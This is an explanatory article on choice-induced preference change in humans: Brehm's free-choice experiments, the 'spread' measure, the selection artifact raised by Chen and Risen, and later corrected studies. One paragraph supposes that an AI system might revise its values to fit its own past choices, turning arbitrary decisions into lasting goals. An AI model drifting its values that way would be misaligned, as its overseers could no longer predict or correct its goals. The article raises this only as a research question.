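# Choice-induced preference change and dissonance reduction in humans

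## What is choice-induced preference change, and how is it measured?

Choice-induced preference change is a change in how much a person values an option, caused by having chosen or rejected it. Someone who hesitates between two jobs and takes one may think, a month later, that it was much the better job. The claim is that choosing can by itself widen the gap between how much she values the two, even if she learns nothing new about either job. Social psychologists have studied the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a case of cognitive dissonance. In the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory, dissonance is the discomfort that comes from holding inconsistent thoughts and pushes people to remove the inconsistency. Economists and neuroscientists began studying preference change later. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, list experiments on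 healthy adults, amnesia patients, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

### Brehm's experiment

According to Harmon-Jones, Nail and Boniecki in *Inconsistency in Cognition*, Jack Brehm ran the first test of Festinger's theory under controlled conditions while he was Festinger's doctoral student at the University of Minnesota. Brehm's 1956 paper, *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, reported on 225 women students who believed they were helping with consumer research. He told them that several manufacturers had contracted for the work, and that because he and a professor were making a good profit from it, each student would take home one of the products.

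The eight products, worth roughly $15 to $30 each, were a coffee-maker, a sandwich grill, a toaster, a desk lamp, a portable radio, a stop watch, a book of art reproductions and a silk-screen print. Each student inspected them for about 15 minutes and marked the desirability of each on a line from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). Brehm then offered her a choice between two of them. He pretended to read the pair off a random schedule, but he picked it using her ratings. She had always rated one item fairly high, at about 5, 6 or 7. The other was rated about one point lower for a hard choice and two or three points lower for an easy one.

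Once she had chosen, the experimenter put the item back in its box, tied the box with string and set it down among her belongings, so she would have no doubt it was hers. She then read four short "research reports" that Brehm had invented, each giving some good and bad points of one product. For about half the students, two of the reports covered the products they had chosen between. Finally, with everything out of sight, she rated all eight products again.

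Another 30 women did not get to choose. Brehm gave each of them a product she had rated about as high as the better item in the other women's pairs, then had her rate all the products again. Earlier studies had found that people think better of an object once they own it, and this group let Brehm separate the effect of owning a product from the effect of choosing it.

Psychologists call the sequence of rating, choosing and rating again the free-choice paradigm. They have since run it with music albums, posters, foods, political candidates and jobs.

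### Spread

The result is usually measured as spread, which is the change in the chosen item's rating from the first rating to the second, minus the change in the rejected item's rating.

spread = (second rating of chosen item − first rating of chosen item) − (second rating of rejected item − first rating of rejected item)

For example, a student might rate a toaster 6.0 and a lamp 5.5, choose the toaster, and then rate them 6.4 and 4.9. Her spread is the toaster's change minus the lamp's, or 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. This is how much the gap between her ratings grew, from 0.5 to 1.5. Some experimenters use rankings instead of ratings and calculate spread from the changes in rank. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), describe a common version in which people rank fifteen items and choose between their seventh and ninth.

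Spread measures only the change in the gap between the two items' ratings, so it can be positive even when nobody has come to like either item more. For example, it is positive when both ratings fall and the rejected item's falls more, as the average ratings did in one of Brehm's groups.

| Group in Brehm's experiment | Women | Chosen item | Rejected item | Spread | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
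| Hard choice, no reports on the two items | 27 | +0.20 | −0.66 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Easy choice, no reports on the two items | 33 | +0.33 | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Hard choice, with reports on them | 27 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Easy choice, with reports on them | 30 | −0.30 | +0.07 | −0.37 | 0.11 |

The last column corrects for drift between the two ratings. An item rated very high once tends to be rated slightly lower the next time, because extreme ratings partly reflect temporary fluctuations. Brehm estimated this drift from the products that had played no part in a choice and subtracted it. The correction makes little difference for the women who read nothing about their two items, but it makes a considerable difference for the others, and in the easy-choice group it changes the spread from negative to slightly positive.

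After correction, spread differed reliably from zero in every group except the easy choice with reports. The gift's rating fell by 0.40, exactly the drift Brehm expected, so its corrected change was 0.00. All the women in the gift group had read a report on their item, so they are best compared with the women who made a hard choice and also read reports. In that hard-choice group, the chosen item's rating barely changed, although drift should have lowered it by about 0.4. Choosing therefore seems to have prevented a fall in the chosen item's rating, and most of the change in the raw ratings was in the item the women gave up.

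Brehm also predicted that spread would be larger after a hard choice than after an easy one. He considered this clearly confirmed, which slightly overstates his results. The difference was in the predicted direction in both halves of the experiment, but it was statistically significant only among the women who had read the reports. He had also excluded 48 women who chose the item they had rated lower. He checked that excluding them could not explain the main result, but Chen and Risen later objected to the practice of excluding people based on what they chose.

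Some experiments measure spread in points on Brehm's scale and others in places in a ranking, so researchers convert the results to Cohen's d to compare them. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the average spread is 0.9 among people who chose and 0.3 in a comparison group, with a standard deviation of 1.2, then d = (0.9 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

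Brehm reported averages and significance levels but no standard deviations. For an average of 0.92 among 27 people to differ from zero at the 1 per cent level, it must be at least about half a standard deviation, so the effect in his strongest group was at least medium. This effect size (d) is measured against zero, so it includes everything that can produce spread. Measuring d against a suitable control group would isolate what choosing adds.

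### Festinger's theory

Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance concerns "cognitions", meaning anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or what she is doing. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated. Two related cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering those two alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "Follows" here refers to what a person expects, not to logic. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, an article for *Scientific American*, gives the example of a person who stands unprotected in the rain and notices that he is not getting wet. Since people differ in what they expect, the same pair of cognitions can be dissonant for one person and not for another.

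Festinger compares dissonance to hunger because it is unpleasant and drives people to reduce it. Its strength depends on how important the thoughts are and on the share of relevant thoughts, weighted by importance, that conflict with the one in question. A hard choice should therefore produce more dissonance than an easy one. Suppose ten equally important considerations bear on a student's choice between the toaster and the lamp. If nine favour the toaster and she chooses it, one in ten conflicts with her choice. If only six favour it, four in ten do. The share should stay below half, because a student whose thoughts mostly favoured the lamp would have chosen it.

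She cannot easily resolve those four thoughts by persuading herself that she took the lamp, since the toaster is in a box beside her. According to the theory, this kind of pressure changes whatever is least resistant to change, which after a choice is usually an opinion. She may therefore change her attitude and decide that the lamp was rather ugly and the toaster is better made than she had thought. She may instead add supporting thoughts by looking for favourable reviews or finding new uses for a toaster. Or she may play the matter down by telling herself that it is only a toaster.

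Spread measures the first of these and can miss the others. A student who shrugs the whole thing off has got rid of her dissonance but shows no spread, so an experiment that finds no spread does not count heavily against the theory. This protects the theory but is also a weakness. Brehm used his invented reports to test a further prediction, that new information with some supporting points would make dissonance easier to reduce. The women who read about their two items should then have shown more spread than those who did not, but they showed slightly less.

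Brehm was also aware of a simpler explanation that needed no special theory about what happens after a decision. People might dislike being torn between two options and escape the conflict by coming to like one more than the other. He saw that similar options could distinguish this explanation from dissonance theory. Choosing between two identical cars is as hard as a choice can be, but it leaves almost no dissonance, because whatever is good about the rejected car is equally good about the chosen one. Conflict avoidance therefore predicts the most change between similar items, while dissonance theory predicts the least.

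He had accidentally offered 30 of his students similar items, such as the toaster and the grill. Among the women who faced a hard choice, those choosing between similar items were more likely to report some conflict than those choosing between dissimilar items (88 per cent against 63), but less likely to move their ratings apart (27 per cent against 59). This favours Festinger, but only 11 women had faced a hard choice between similar items, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

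Festinger also considered timing essential. He held that a person is in conflict before a decision and that dissonance begins only once she has committed herself. He supported this with an experiment by Jon Jecker, in which high-school girls rated twelve hit records, chose one of two middling ones as a gift, and rated them all again. The girls knew there was a slight chance of getting both records. Some gave their second ratings before learning whether they would get one or both, some after getting both, and some after getting only the one they chose. Spread was large for the girls who got one record and close to zero for the other two groups. Festinger concluded that dissonance reduction starts only when the decision is made and its outcome is clear. Researchers who think preferences change during deliberation have since disputed this.

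### Why it matters, and what spread leaves open

Standard economic theory takes a person's preferences as given and assumes that her choices express them. A shopper buys tea because she prefers it to coffee, and buying it doesn't change that preference, so an economist can infer what people want from what they buy. Izuma and Murayama describe choice-induced preference change as a challenge to this vital assumption. If choosing changes preferences, someone who was indifferent between A, B and C and happened to take A over B may later choose C over B. An observer would record a settled preference for C over B, though it came from an arbitrary earlier choice. This is path dependence, in which the final state depends on the order or outcome of early steps and not only on the starting point and the evidence. Economists do allow that people learn what they like by consuming things, but Brehm's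 students had not yet used their toasters, which were still tied up with string.

Spread is a difference between ratings. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that psychologists have commonly viewed it as a form of dissonance reduction. That view combines three claims that need separate evidence: that preferences changed, that discomfort changed them, and that the change will last.

The most basic of these questions is whether choosing changes preferences at all. Chen and Risen argue that the free-choice paradigm cannot answer it, because a choice also reveals which item a person already preferred, and sorting items by that choice spreads the ratings of chosen and rejected items apart even when nobody's preferences change. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid this artifact and concluded that choosing does change preferences (*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects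 them*).

A reader could accept that answer and still reject Festinger's explanation. According to self-perception theory, for example, people infer what they like from their own behavior, without needing to feel any discomfort.

Brehm took his second ratings in the same session as the choice, so his experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond that session. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people chose between similar holiday destinations and still rated the ones they had chosen more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instruction.

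Suppose an AI system settles conflicts among its own values and then revises those values to fit its decisions. If choosing alone shifts what it values, an early decision between nearly equal options could become a lasting goal. How far the human evidence supports that worry depends on all three answers, because a change driven by felt discomfort may have no counterpart in a machine, while a change that comes from inspecting one's own past choices could easily have one.

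## Why do people with fixed preferences seem to change them in these experiments?

Suppose a man rates two posters 7 out of 10 each, but his true liking is 7.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. His true liking for a poster is the average rating he would give it if he rated it many times in different moods. An experimenter then asks him to choose one. He has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the poster he prefers and a 20 per cent chance of choosing the other, because he is sometimes careless or distracted. After choosing, he rates both again.

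His second ratings are as noisy as his first, but on average he rates the poster he prefers one point higher. Because his first ratings were equal, that whole point counts as spread, +1 if he took the poster he prefers and −1 if he took the other.

expected spread = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

His liking for the posters has not changed. The spread of 0.6 appears because the experimenter lets his existing preference decide which poster to call "chosen", and then finds that he rates the chosen one higher. If he had tossed a coin instead, the expected spread would have been 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The selection artifact is spread that appears without any change of preference, because the choice used to sort the items reveals preferences that already existed.

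### Chen and Risen's proof

Chen and Risen set out to prove that the free-choice paradigm always has this problem. They did not claim that people's preferences really stay fixed during an experiment. They assumed it in order to show that spread would appear anyway, and they added three assumptions that they thought nobody would dispute:

1. Ratings are unbiased. A person sometimes rates an item too high and sometimes too low, but on average her rating equals her true liking.
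2. Preferences at least partly guide choices. Offered two items, she is more likely than not to take the one she prefers.
3. Ratings are imperfect. If she rates one item above another, she probably prefers it, but not certainly.

Now suppose she first rates item X higher than item Y by D points. Call X's lead over Y in her second ratings the second gap. If she takes X, her spread is the second gap minus D. If she takes Y, it is D minus the second gap. The proof then runs as follows:

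1. Preferences have not changed, so across many people the second gap averages D.
2. Choices reveal preferences, so the people who take X like it more, relative to Y, than the people who take Y do.
3. The second gap is therefore larger among the people who take X. Since it averages D over everyone, it must average more than D among the people who take X and less than D among the people who take Y.
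4. Both groups therefore show positive spread, and so does the whole sample.

For example, suppose D is 1 and three-quarters of the people take X. If their second gap averages 1.2, the others' must average 0.4 for the overall average to be 1. The people who took X then show a spread of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, the people who took Y show a spread of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the average across everyone is 0.3.

Leaving out the people who took the lower-rated item, as Brehm did, still leaves a spread of 0.2 in the example. A control group that rates the items twice without choosing would show zero spread, because it includes the people who would have taken Y. Comparing the two groups would make choosing appear to have an effect of 0.2, when the difference came entirely from leaving people out. Brehm's gift group has the same weakness, since a woman who receives a toaster as a gift reveals nothing about whether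 she prefers toasters to lamps.

### The children and the stickers

The problem is easiest to see in an experiment that measures a second choice instead of a second rating. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) tested four-year-old children with stickers and capuchin monkeys with coloured M&M's. They picked three stickers, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. The child first chose between A and B. If she took A, she then chose between B, which she had turned down, and C.

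Egan and colleagues reasoned that a child who liked all three items equally would take B, the one she had turned down, half the time, unless rejecting it had made it less attractive to her. The children took it only 37 per cent of the time. Children who were given an item at first, instead of choosing one, took B 53 per cent of the time. The monkeys also avoided what they had turned down, and the experimenters concluded that both species rationalize their decisions.

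Chen and Risen objected that a child who has taken A over B should then take B over C about one time in three, not half the time, if her preferences never change. A child who seems to like three stickers equally will usually have some slight order of preference, and there are six possible orders. If she chose A over B according to her preference, only three remain possible: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. B is ahead of C only in the first. The children who made no first choice revealed nothing about their preferences, so all six orders remain possible for them and the right benchmark is half. Stable preferences thus predict that children will take B roughly 33 per cent of the time after a first choice and 50 per cent of the time without one. The experimenters observed 37 and 53 per cent.

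The reasoning is the same as in the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of the doors the contestant did not pick. People tend to think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. They forget that the host knew where the prize was and avoided it, so his choice of door gave information about where it was.

The figure of one third is only an approximation, because it assumes that children always take the sticker they prefer. If they do so 80 per cent of the time, stable preferences predict that they will take B about 44 per cent of the time, and the observed 37 per cent begins to look low again. The prediction falls to 37 per cent only if they follow their preference about 94 per cent of the time. The psychologists Sagarin and Skowronski replied to Chen with a related point, that choices reflect preferences imperfectly. So the children's results don't show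 that rejecting a sticker made them like it less, but they don't quite rule it out either, because the prediction depends on how consistently four-year-olds choose the sticker they prefer.

### Choosing after both rankings

An experimenter can measure the artifact with the rate-rate-choose control, in which people rate or rank the items twice and then choose between two of them. The experimenter calculates spread as before, by checking whether the item they chose had moved up between the first rating and the second. These people had not yet chosen when they gave their ratings, so any spread must come from what the choice reveals. If people who choose after the first rating but before the second show more spread, choosing may have caused the excess.

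In their first experiment, Chen and Risen had 80 University of Chicago students rank fifteen postcard-sized art prints by how much they would like to own them. The students then made six choices between pairs of prints, ranked the original fifteen again, and made six more choices. They knew they would take home a full-sized poster of one of the prints they chose. The critical choice was between the prints a student had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking and half made it after. All the other pairs were of new prints.

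The second experiment was designed to make dissonance more likely. In the first, a student who chose a print had only about an 8 per cent chance of getting it, so she may have felt little need to justify the choice. This time 100 students each made one choice before the second ranking and one after it, and knew they would get the print they chose.

| Average spread, in places (number of people) | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
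|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | 2.20 (40) | 1.75 (40) |
| Took the print first ranked seventh | 1.36 (28) | 1.14 (29) |
| Took the print first ranked ninth | 4.17 (12) | 3.36 (11) |
| Second experiment, everyone | 1.94 (50) | 0.94 (50) |
| Took the print first ranked seventh | 1.31 (39) | 0.61 (38) |
| Took the print first ranked ninth | 4.18 (11) | 2.00 (12) |

In both experiments, the students who had not yet chosen showed clear spread. In the first, their spread was four-fifths as large as that of the students who had chosen, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. A traditional analysis would still have found an effect. When Chen and Risen left out the twelve students who had chosen the lower-ranked print, as Brehm would have done, and compared the other 28 with all the students who had not yet chosen, the difference was statistically significant (p = .046).

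The late choosers' changes don't fit the idea that they were reducing dissonance from the ranking itself. If ranking one print above another is already a choice, and they were justifying it, they should all have moved the seventh print up and the ninth down. But the students who later took the ninth print had moved them the other way. The late choosers also can't have been preparing for the choice, because they didn't know which pair was coming.

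The second experiment gives some evidence that choosing changes preferences. Students who chose between the two rankings showed one place more spread than those who chose after both, though the difference just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). The effect on the students who chose between rankings is d = 0.77 when measured against zero, as in the older studies, but about 0.38 when measured against the late choosers. The first experiment is only weak evidence against an effect of 0.38, because an experiment with 40 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

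The control works only if a late choice reveals as much about preferences as an early one. Chen and Risen checked this roughly. In the first experiment, 30 per cent of early choosers and 28 per cent of late choosers went against their first ranking, and 13 and 10 per cent, respectively, went against their second. But they acknowledged that a proper test would need a more detailed model of how people choose. If tastes drift during the session, for example, a choice made at the end will fit the second ranking better than the first, while a choice made in the middle will fit both about equally. The late choosers would then show a larger artifact than the early choosers, and the comparison would understate the effect of choosing.

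### How noise produces the artifact

Nobody can observe a person's true liking in a real experiment, so Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment on a computer, where they could set everyone's true likings and hold them fixed. Each of ten simulated participants had a true liking for each of 80 items. The program added random noise to these likings to produce first ratings from 1 to 10, then paired items with equal ratings. The participant chose one item from each pair, usually the one with the higher true liking. The program then added fresh noise to the same true likings to produce the second ratings. Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen items had higher second ratings on average than the rejected ones.

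In the simulation, when both items had high ratings, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both had low ratings, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Noise alone produces this pattern. Two items that both get a 9 were probably both overrated the first time, so both ratings tend to fall the second time. The item the person truly likes more was less overrated, so its rating falls less, and it is usually the one she chooses. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because people most need to justify giving up something attractive or taking something unattractive. Brehm's hard choices, which were between fairly attractive products, also showed it.

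Noise in the choices always shrinks the artifact, because a more random choice reveals less about what the person prefers. Noise in the ratings can enlarge or shrink it. If people rated perfectly, they would like two equally rated items equally, and the choice between them would reveal no preference. With some noise in the first rating, the experimenter can pair items that the person does not like equally. According to Izuma and Murayama, noise in the second rating then tends to mask this difference, so they found the largest artifact at intermediate levels of noise. The masking presumably depends on the ends of the ten-point scale, because on an unlimited scale, errors that average out to zero would leave the expected spread unchanged, as they do in the example of the posters.

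Experimenters can remove the artifact by making the choice uninformative, as blind-choice experiments do, or they can measure it with a late choice and subtract it.

### Why hard choices show more of it

The simulation produced a lot of spread after hard choices and no noticeable spread after easy ones, even though it did not include dissonance. Brehm had predicted this difference from dissonance theory, so his prediction is a weaker test of the theory than it seemed.

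If a person rates one item 8 and another 4 and then chooses the 8, the experimenter learns almost nothing new, because nearly everyone with those ratings would do the same. If the ratings are 6 and 5, many people will choose the 5, and those who do probably liked it more than their first rating suggested. The experimenter therefore learns the most from a choice when the first ratings are close, which is also when the choice is hard.

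A second effect, regression to the mean, widens the difference. Ratings that are far apart tend to move closer together the next time. If the 8 and the 4 become 7.6 and 4.4 on average, the spread is −0.8 for people who take the 8, and hardly anyone takes the 4 to offset this. Brehm corrected for this regression, but his correction could not account for the information in the choices.

Chen and Risen suggested a cleaner test in which people make hard and easy choices both before and after the second rating. Dissonance theory predicts that hard choices will produce more spread than easy ones only when the choice comes before the second rating. The artifact would produce a difference in both cases.

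### A counterexample to the theorem

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) agreed that the standard experiment is flawed, but they found a mistake in the proof and showed that the theorem is false as stated. Their counterexample describes hypothetical people who satisfy all three assumptions and whose preferences never change, but whose expected spread is negative.

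These people rate two items. Their true liking is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 for the first item and 2, 3 or 4 for the second. Their ratings are sometimes one point too high or too low. They usually choose the item they prefer, and they choose at random if they like both equally. Alós-Ferrer and Shi allow ratings to be too high up to a quarter of the time, too low up to a quarter of the time, and choices to be mistaken less than half the time. For example, suppose ratings are one point too high 20 per cent of the time and one point too low 20 per cent of the time, and people choose against their preference 10 per cent of the time.

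The experimenter now selects the people who first rated the second item exactly two points above the first. One of them rated the items 0 and 2. Nobody's true liking is 0, so her true liking for the first item must be 1, and she rated it a point too low. Her true liking for the second item has a 75 per cent chance of being 2 and a 25 per cent chance of being 3, so the true gap is 1 or 2, and averages 1.25.

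When she rates the items again, she will on average put them 1.25 points apart instead of 2. Her expected spread is 1.25 − 2 = −0.75 if she took the second item, which she prefers (a 90 per cent chance), and +0.75 if she took the first (a 10 per cent chance).

expected spread = 0.9 × (−0.75) + 0.1 × 0.75 = −0.6

A similar but longer calculation gives an expected spread of −0.12 for a person who rated the items 1 and 3. The other ratings two points apart are 2 and 4, which also give −0.12, and 3 and 5, which give −0.6. The average, weighted by how often each pair of ratings occurs, is −0.2. The result does not depend on the second item being generally more popular. In another example from Alós-Ferrer and Shi, both items have the same range of true likings, and the expected spread is still negative for items rated two points apart.

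The first step of the proof is wrong. It says that if preferences are stable, the second gap will on average equal the first. That would be true if the experimenter chose pairs of items at random, but she chooses them because their first ratings were D points apart, and some of those ratings were D points apart by luck. With the numbers above, the second gap averages 1.67 points, not 2. In a more extreme case, if the imaginary people had rated the items 0 and 5, their true likings could only be 1 and 4, so the second gap would average 3.

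Chen and Risen knew about regression to the mean. They called the equality a simplification, reasonable in their view because experimenters usually pick items from the middle of the range, and they gave a fuller proof in an appendix. There they claimed only that people who choose will show more spread than a control group who rate twice and never choose, since regression affects both groups. The counterexample does not refute this weaker claim. The gap would shrink by 0.33 among people who never chose but by only 0.2 among those who did, so choosing would still appear to have an effect.

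Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a separate counterexample to the appendix. They take the same two items but consider people who first rated them equally. More of these people truly prefer the second item, so the gap between their ratings grows by 0.33 on average even without a choice. If they choose against their preferences more than about a fifth of the time, the choosers' ratings spread by less than that. This refutes the general claim, but it requires fairly erratic choosers and a gap that grows, whereas the appendix assumed that gaps shrink.

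### Why equal ratings still produce spread

The opening example and the counterexample fit one formula. Let D again be the gap between the first ratings, let g be the true gap between the same two items, and let p be the probability that the person takes the item she first rated higher (or, if she rated them equally, whichever item g is measured in favour of). Then:

expected spread = p × (g − D) + (1 − p) × (D − g) = (2p − 1) × (g − D)

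For the two posters, D is 0, g is 1 and p is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.6. When the first ratings are equal, the formula reduces to (2p − 1) × g. This can never be negative, because both factors are positive if she truly prefers the item (p is above a half) and both are negative if she truly prefers the other one (p is below a half).

When D is larger than zero, the true gap is usually smaller than D because of regression to the mean, so g − D is negative. Most people still choose the item they rated higher, so 2p − 1 is positive and the product of the two terms is negative. Average spread is below zero if regression outweighs the information in the choices, and above zero if the information outweighs regression.

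Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that spread is always positive for equally rated items, even if preferences don't change. They added the assumption that equal ratings do not guarantee equal liking, and required the errors in ratings and choices to be independent of one another. The result also holds for small gaps between ratings, but how small depends on the rating scale. In their largest simulation, with 80 options and ratings from 1 to 19, average spread was negative for items only two points apart.

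The rate-rate-choose control does not depend on any of this. In the counterexample, people who choose after both ratings have the same expected spread of −0.2 as people who choose before the second rating, so subtracting one group's spread from the other's correctly gives zero. The control also shows the artifact's direction in practice. Chen and Risen used prints two places apart in a ranking of fifteen, and in both experiments spread was positive among the students who had not yet chosen. At least in that common design, the artifact makes the effect of choosing look larger than it is.

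### What becomes of the older studies

Chen and Risen argued that spread in the standard experiment is not evidence of dissonance reduction, because people with fixed preferences could produce it too. They were particularly worried about studies of unusual groups, such as one in which Lieberman and colleagues found spread in patients with amnesia. That result seemed to show that people can reduce dissonance about a choice without remembering it. But the late choosers in the art-print experiments also showed spread, and they could not remember their choice because they had not made it yet. Chen and Risen thought it premature to revise dissonance theory because of findings like the amnesia result. They raised the same objection to a brain-imaging study in which activity in the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, differed more between chosen and rejected options after the decision than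 before. If that activity is a noisy measure of preference, the artifact will affect it just as it affects ratings.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi concluded that choosing probably does change preferences, though studies have often overestimated by how much. They argued that because fixed preferences can produce negative spread as well as positive, decades of experiments that measured only the artifact should have found negative spread fairly often, but the results were consistently positive. They acknowledged that researchers may have failed to publish negative results.

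This argument is weaker than it looks because most of the older experiments used pairs with close ratings, since hard choices matter most according to dissonance theory. For such pairs, Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own theorem and simulations mostly predict positive spread without any change of preference, so the artifact would produce about the same long run of positive results. Their argument is stronger for experiments with wider gaps, though they acknowledge that it needs data on items with unequal ratings. Both sides agree that new experiments should use better designs, and the studies that use them find a smaller effect.

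Many of the older studies compared the size of the spread between groups rather than testing whether it exists. For example, spread was smaller in people who had just affirmed their own values, and smaller in Japanese participants than in North Americans. Chen and Risen concede that the artifact does not obviously predict these differences, but they point out that it could. If one group ranks things more consistently, or chooses less according to personal taste, its choices will reveal less about the errors in its ratings. Izuma and Murayama think such comparisons may well be valid where the experimenter assigned people to groups at random, provided the treatment did not change how noisy their ratings or choices were. They are more doubtful about using spread to measure preference change in an individual. In their own brain-imaging experiment, the spread a person showed in the standard procedure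 explained only about 28 per cent of the variation in corrected preference change.

Some findings avoid this problem because somebody else made the choice. Lyubomirsky and Ross asked high-school students to rate the colleges they had applied to, before and after the colleges replied. The students lowered their ratings of colleges they had turned down, which is open to the usual objection. But they also lowered their ratings of colleges that had rejected them, and an admissions office's decision reveals nothing about which college the applicant prefers.

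*On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) points out that the objection also does not apply to the other main kinds of dissonance experiment. In induced compliance, people argue for a view they do not hold, and in effort justification they go through something unpleasant to join a group. Chen and Risen explain that in well-run versions virtually everyone agrees to take part. The participants believe they had a choice, but because almost all of them chose the same thing, the experimenter cannot sort them by their choices. If a quarter had refused to argue for the view, those who remained would probably have been the ones who objected to it least, and the artifact would return.

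## How large is the effect once the artifact is removed?

The rate-rate-choose control does not need a separate group of people, because each person can choose between some pairs of items before the second rating and between other pairs after it.

Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, used this design with foods while scanning people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen. Ratings spread further apart for pairs people had already chosen between than for pairs they chose between later, and the extra change was in the rejected foods. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, changed in much the same way.

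The scans make it less likely that people remembered what they had rejected and rated it lower just to look consistent, because it would be harder for them to change activity in the striatum to match. But the scans came from the same people making the same choices, so they aren't independent evidence. If late choices revealed less about preferences than early ones, both measures would be biased in the same direction. The difference in ratings was also statistically fragile. Izuma and Murayama acknowledge that it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value.

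Coppin and colleagues (2014), in *Choice both affects and reflects preferences*, used the same two sequences in one study with faces and another with odours. After subtracting the artifact, they found that liking fell for the odours people had rejected, but found no change for the odours people had chosen or for faces.

Patchy results like these are common. *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and Bode, 2017) lists earlier studies that corrected for the artifact and used ratings or rankings. Some found no effect. Izuma and colleagues found a change only in rejected items, as did Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*. Two other teams found a change only in chosen items. One of them, Sharot and colleagues (2012), studied holiday destinations.

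Small samples alone may explain why studies find that odours and foods lose value while holidays gain it. Suppose choosing raises the value of the chosen item and lowers that of the rejected one, each by 0.4 standard deviations. A study of 25 people who serve as their own controls would detect each change slightly less than half the time. If the two tests were independent, about half of such studies would detect only one of the changes, and about a quarter would detect neither.

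### Bids instead of ratings

Voigt and colleagues suspected that the ratings were part of the problem, because people have little reason to rate carefully. Nothing happens to a person who rates a chocolate bar 6 out of 8 when she really likes it 5. The researchers therefore asked people in Melbourne how much they would pay for snacks.

The participants had not eaten for four hours, and each received 4 Australian dollars to bid with. They bid on 160 snacks, chose between pairs for which they had bid similar amounts, bid on everything again, and then chose between the remaining pairs. Afterwards the experimenters picked one of the chosen snacks at random and drew a random price between $0 and $4. If the participant's bid was at least as high as the price, she bought the snack at that price, and otherwise she kept her money.

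Under this procedure, a participant does best by bidding exactly what the snack is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $2. If she bids $3 and the price comes out at $2.50, she overpays by 50 cents. If she bids $1 and the price comes out at $1.50, she misses the chance to buy it for 50 cents less than it is worth to her.

Half the snacks were really for sale, and a label before each snack told participants whether it was. A separate group rated 80 snacks for liking and made no bids. In a second experiment, one group saw only snacks that were for sale and another only snacks that were not. The table gives the average spread for hard choices, calculated from the changes Voigt and colleagues report for chosen and rejected snacks. The last column gives the correlation between people's first and second valuations, which would be 1 if the first valuations perfectly predicted the second.

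| Group (number of people) | Spread, chose between valuations | Spread, chose after both | Difference | Correlation of the two valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, liking from 1 to 8 (39) | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| First experiment, bids, not for sale (35) | $0.39 | $0.01 | $0.38 | 0.80 |
| First experiment, bids, for sale (the same 35) | $0.40 | $0.01 | $0.39 | 0.87 |
| Second experiment, bids, not for sale (33) | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.08 | 0.53 |
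| Second experiment, bids, for sale (33) | $0.33 | $0.19 | $0.14 | 0.70 |

The people who rated snacks for liking showed slightly more spread on the pairs they had not yet chosen between than on the pairs they had, so the artifact could account for all of their spread. A repeat with 35 new people also gave no clear effect. The people who bid showed a sizeable effect. Voigt and colleagues concluded that choosing changes what people will pay, and that the change is robust only when they can buy the goods.

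The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In the second experiment, participants who saw only snacks that were not for sale still showed significantly more spread for the early pairs than for the late ones (p = .04). Separate tests for chosen and rejected snacks were not significant in this group, but they have less power. The effect was larger in the group that could buy the snacks (14 cents versus 8), but Voigt and colleagues report no test of whether the two groups differed. In the first experiment, whether a snack was for sale made no difference. They suggest that participants there stopped paying attention to the labels, which is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

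The absence of an effect on liking is also hard to interpret, because the liking ratings were so unstable. The correlation between people's first and second ratings of a snack was 0.13, so the first rating barely predicted the second. In the hard pairs, people even tended to choose the snack they had first rated slightly lower. Only a very large change would show up in ratings this noisy, and Voigt and colleagues accept that the unreliability may have hidden a real effect.

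The bids also illustrate how the artifact grows with noise. It was close to zero in the first experiment, where people's two sets of bids agreed closely, and between 16 and 19 cents in the second, where they agreed less well. The larger artifact accounts for most of the fall in the estimated effect from 39 cents to 14, since spread after an early choice hardly changed.

The effect on bids in the first experiment was large when measured in standard deviations, but its exact size is uncertain because the separate tests for chosen and rejected snacks imply a much stronger combined result than Voigt and colleagues report. The 14 cents from the second experiment is probably the safer figure. It is the change in the gap between the bids for two snacks, not in either bid, and it equals 7 per cent of that group's average bid of $1.98. After easy choices, Voigt and colleagues found no extra spread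 in any group.

### Comparing items that never met

In *Choices and preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2012) tried to avoid the artifact instead of measuring it. In their implicit-choice design, people rated 80 items, chose between pairs, and rated everything again, but the two items whose ratings the experimenters compared never appeared in the same pair.

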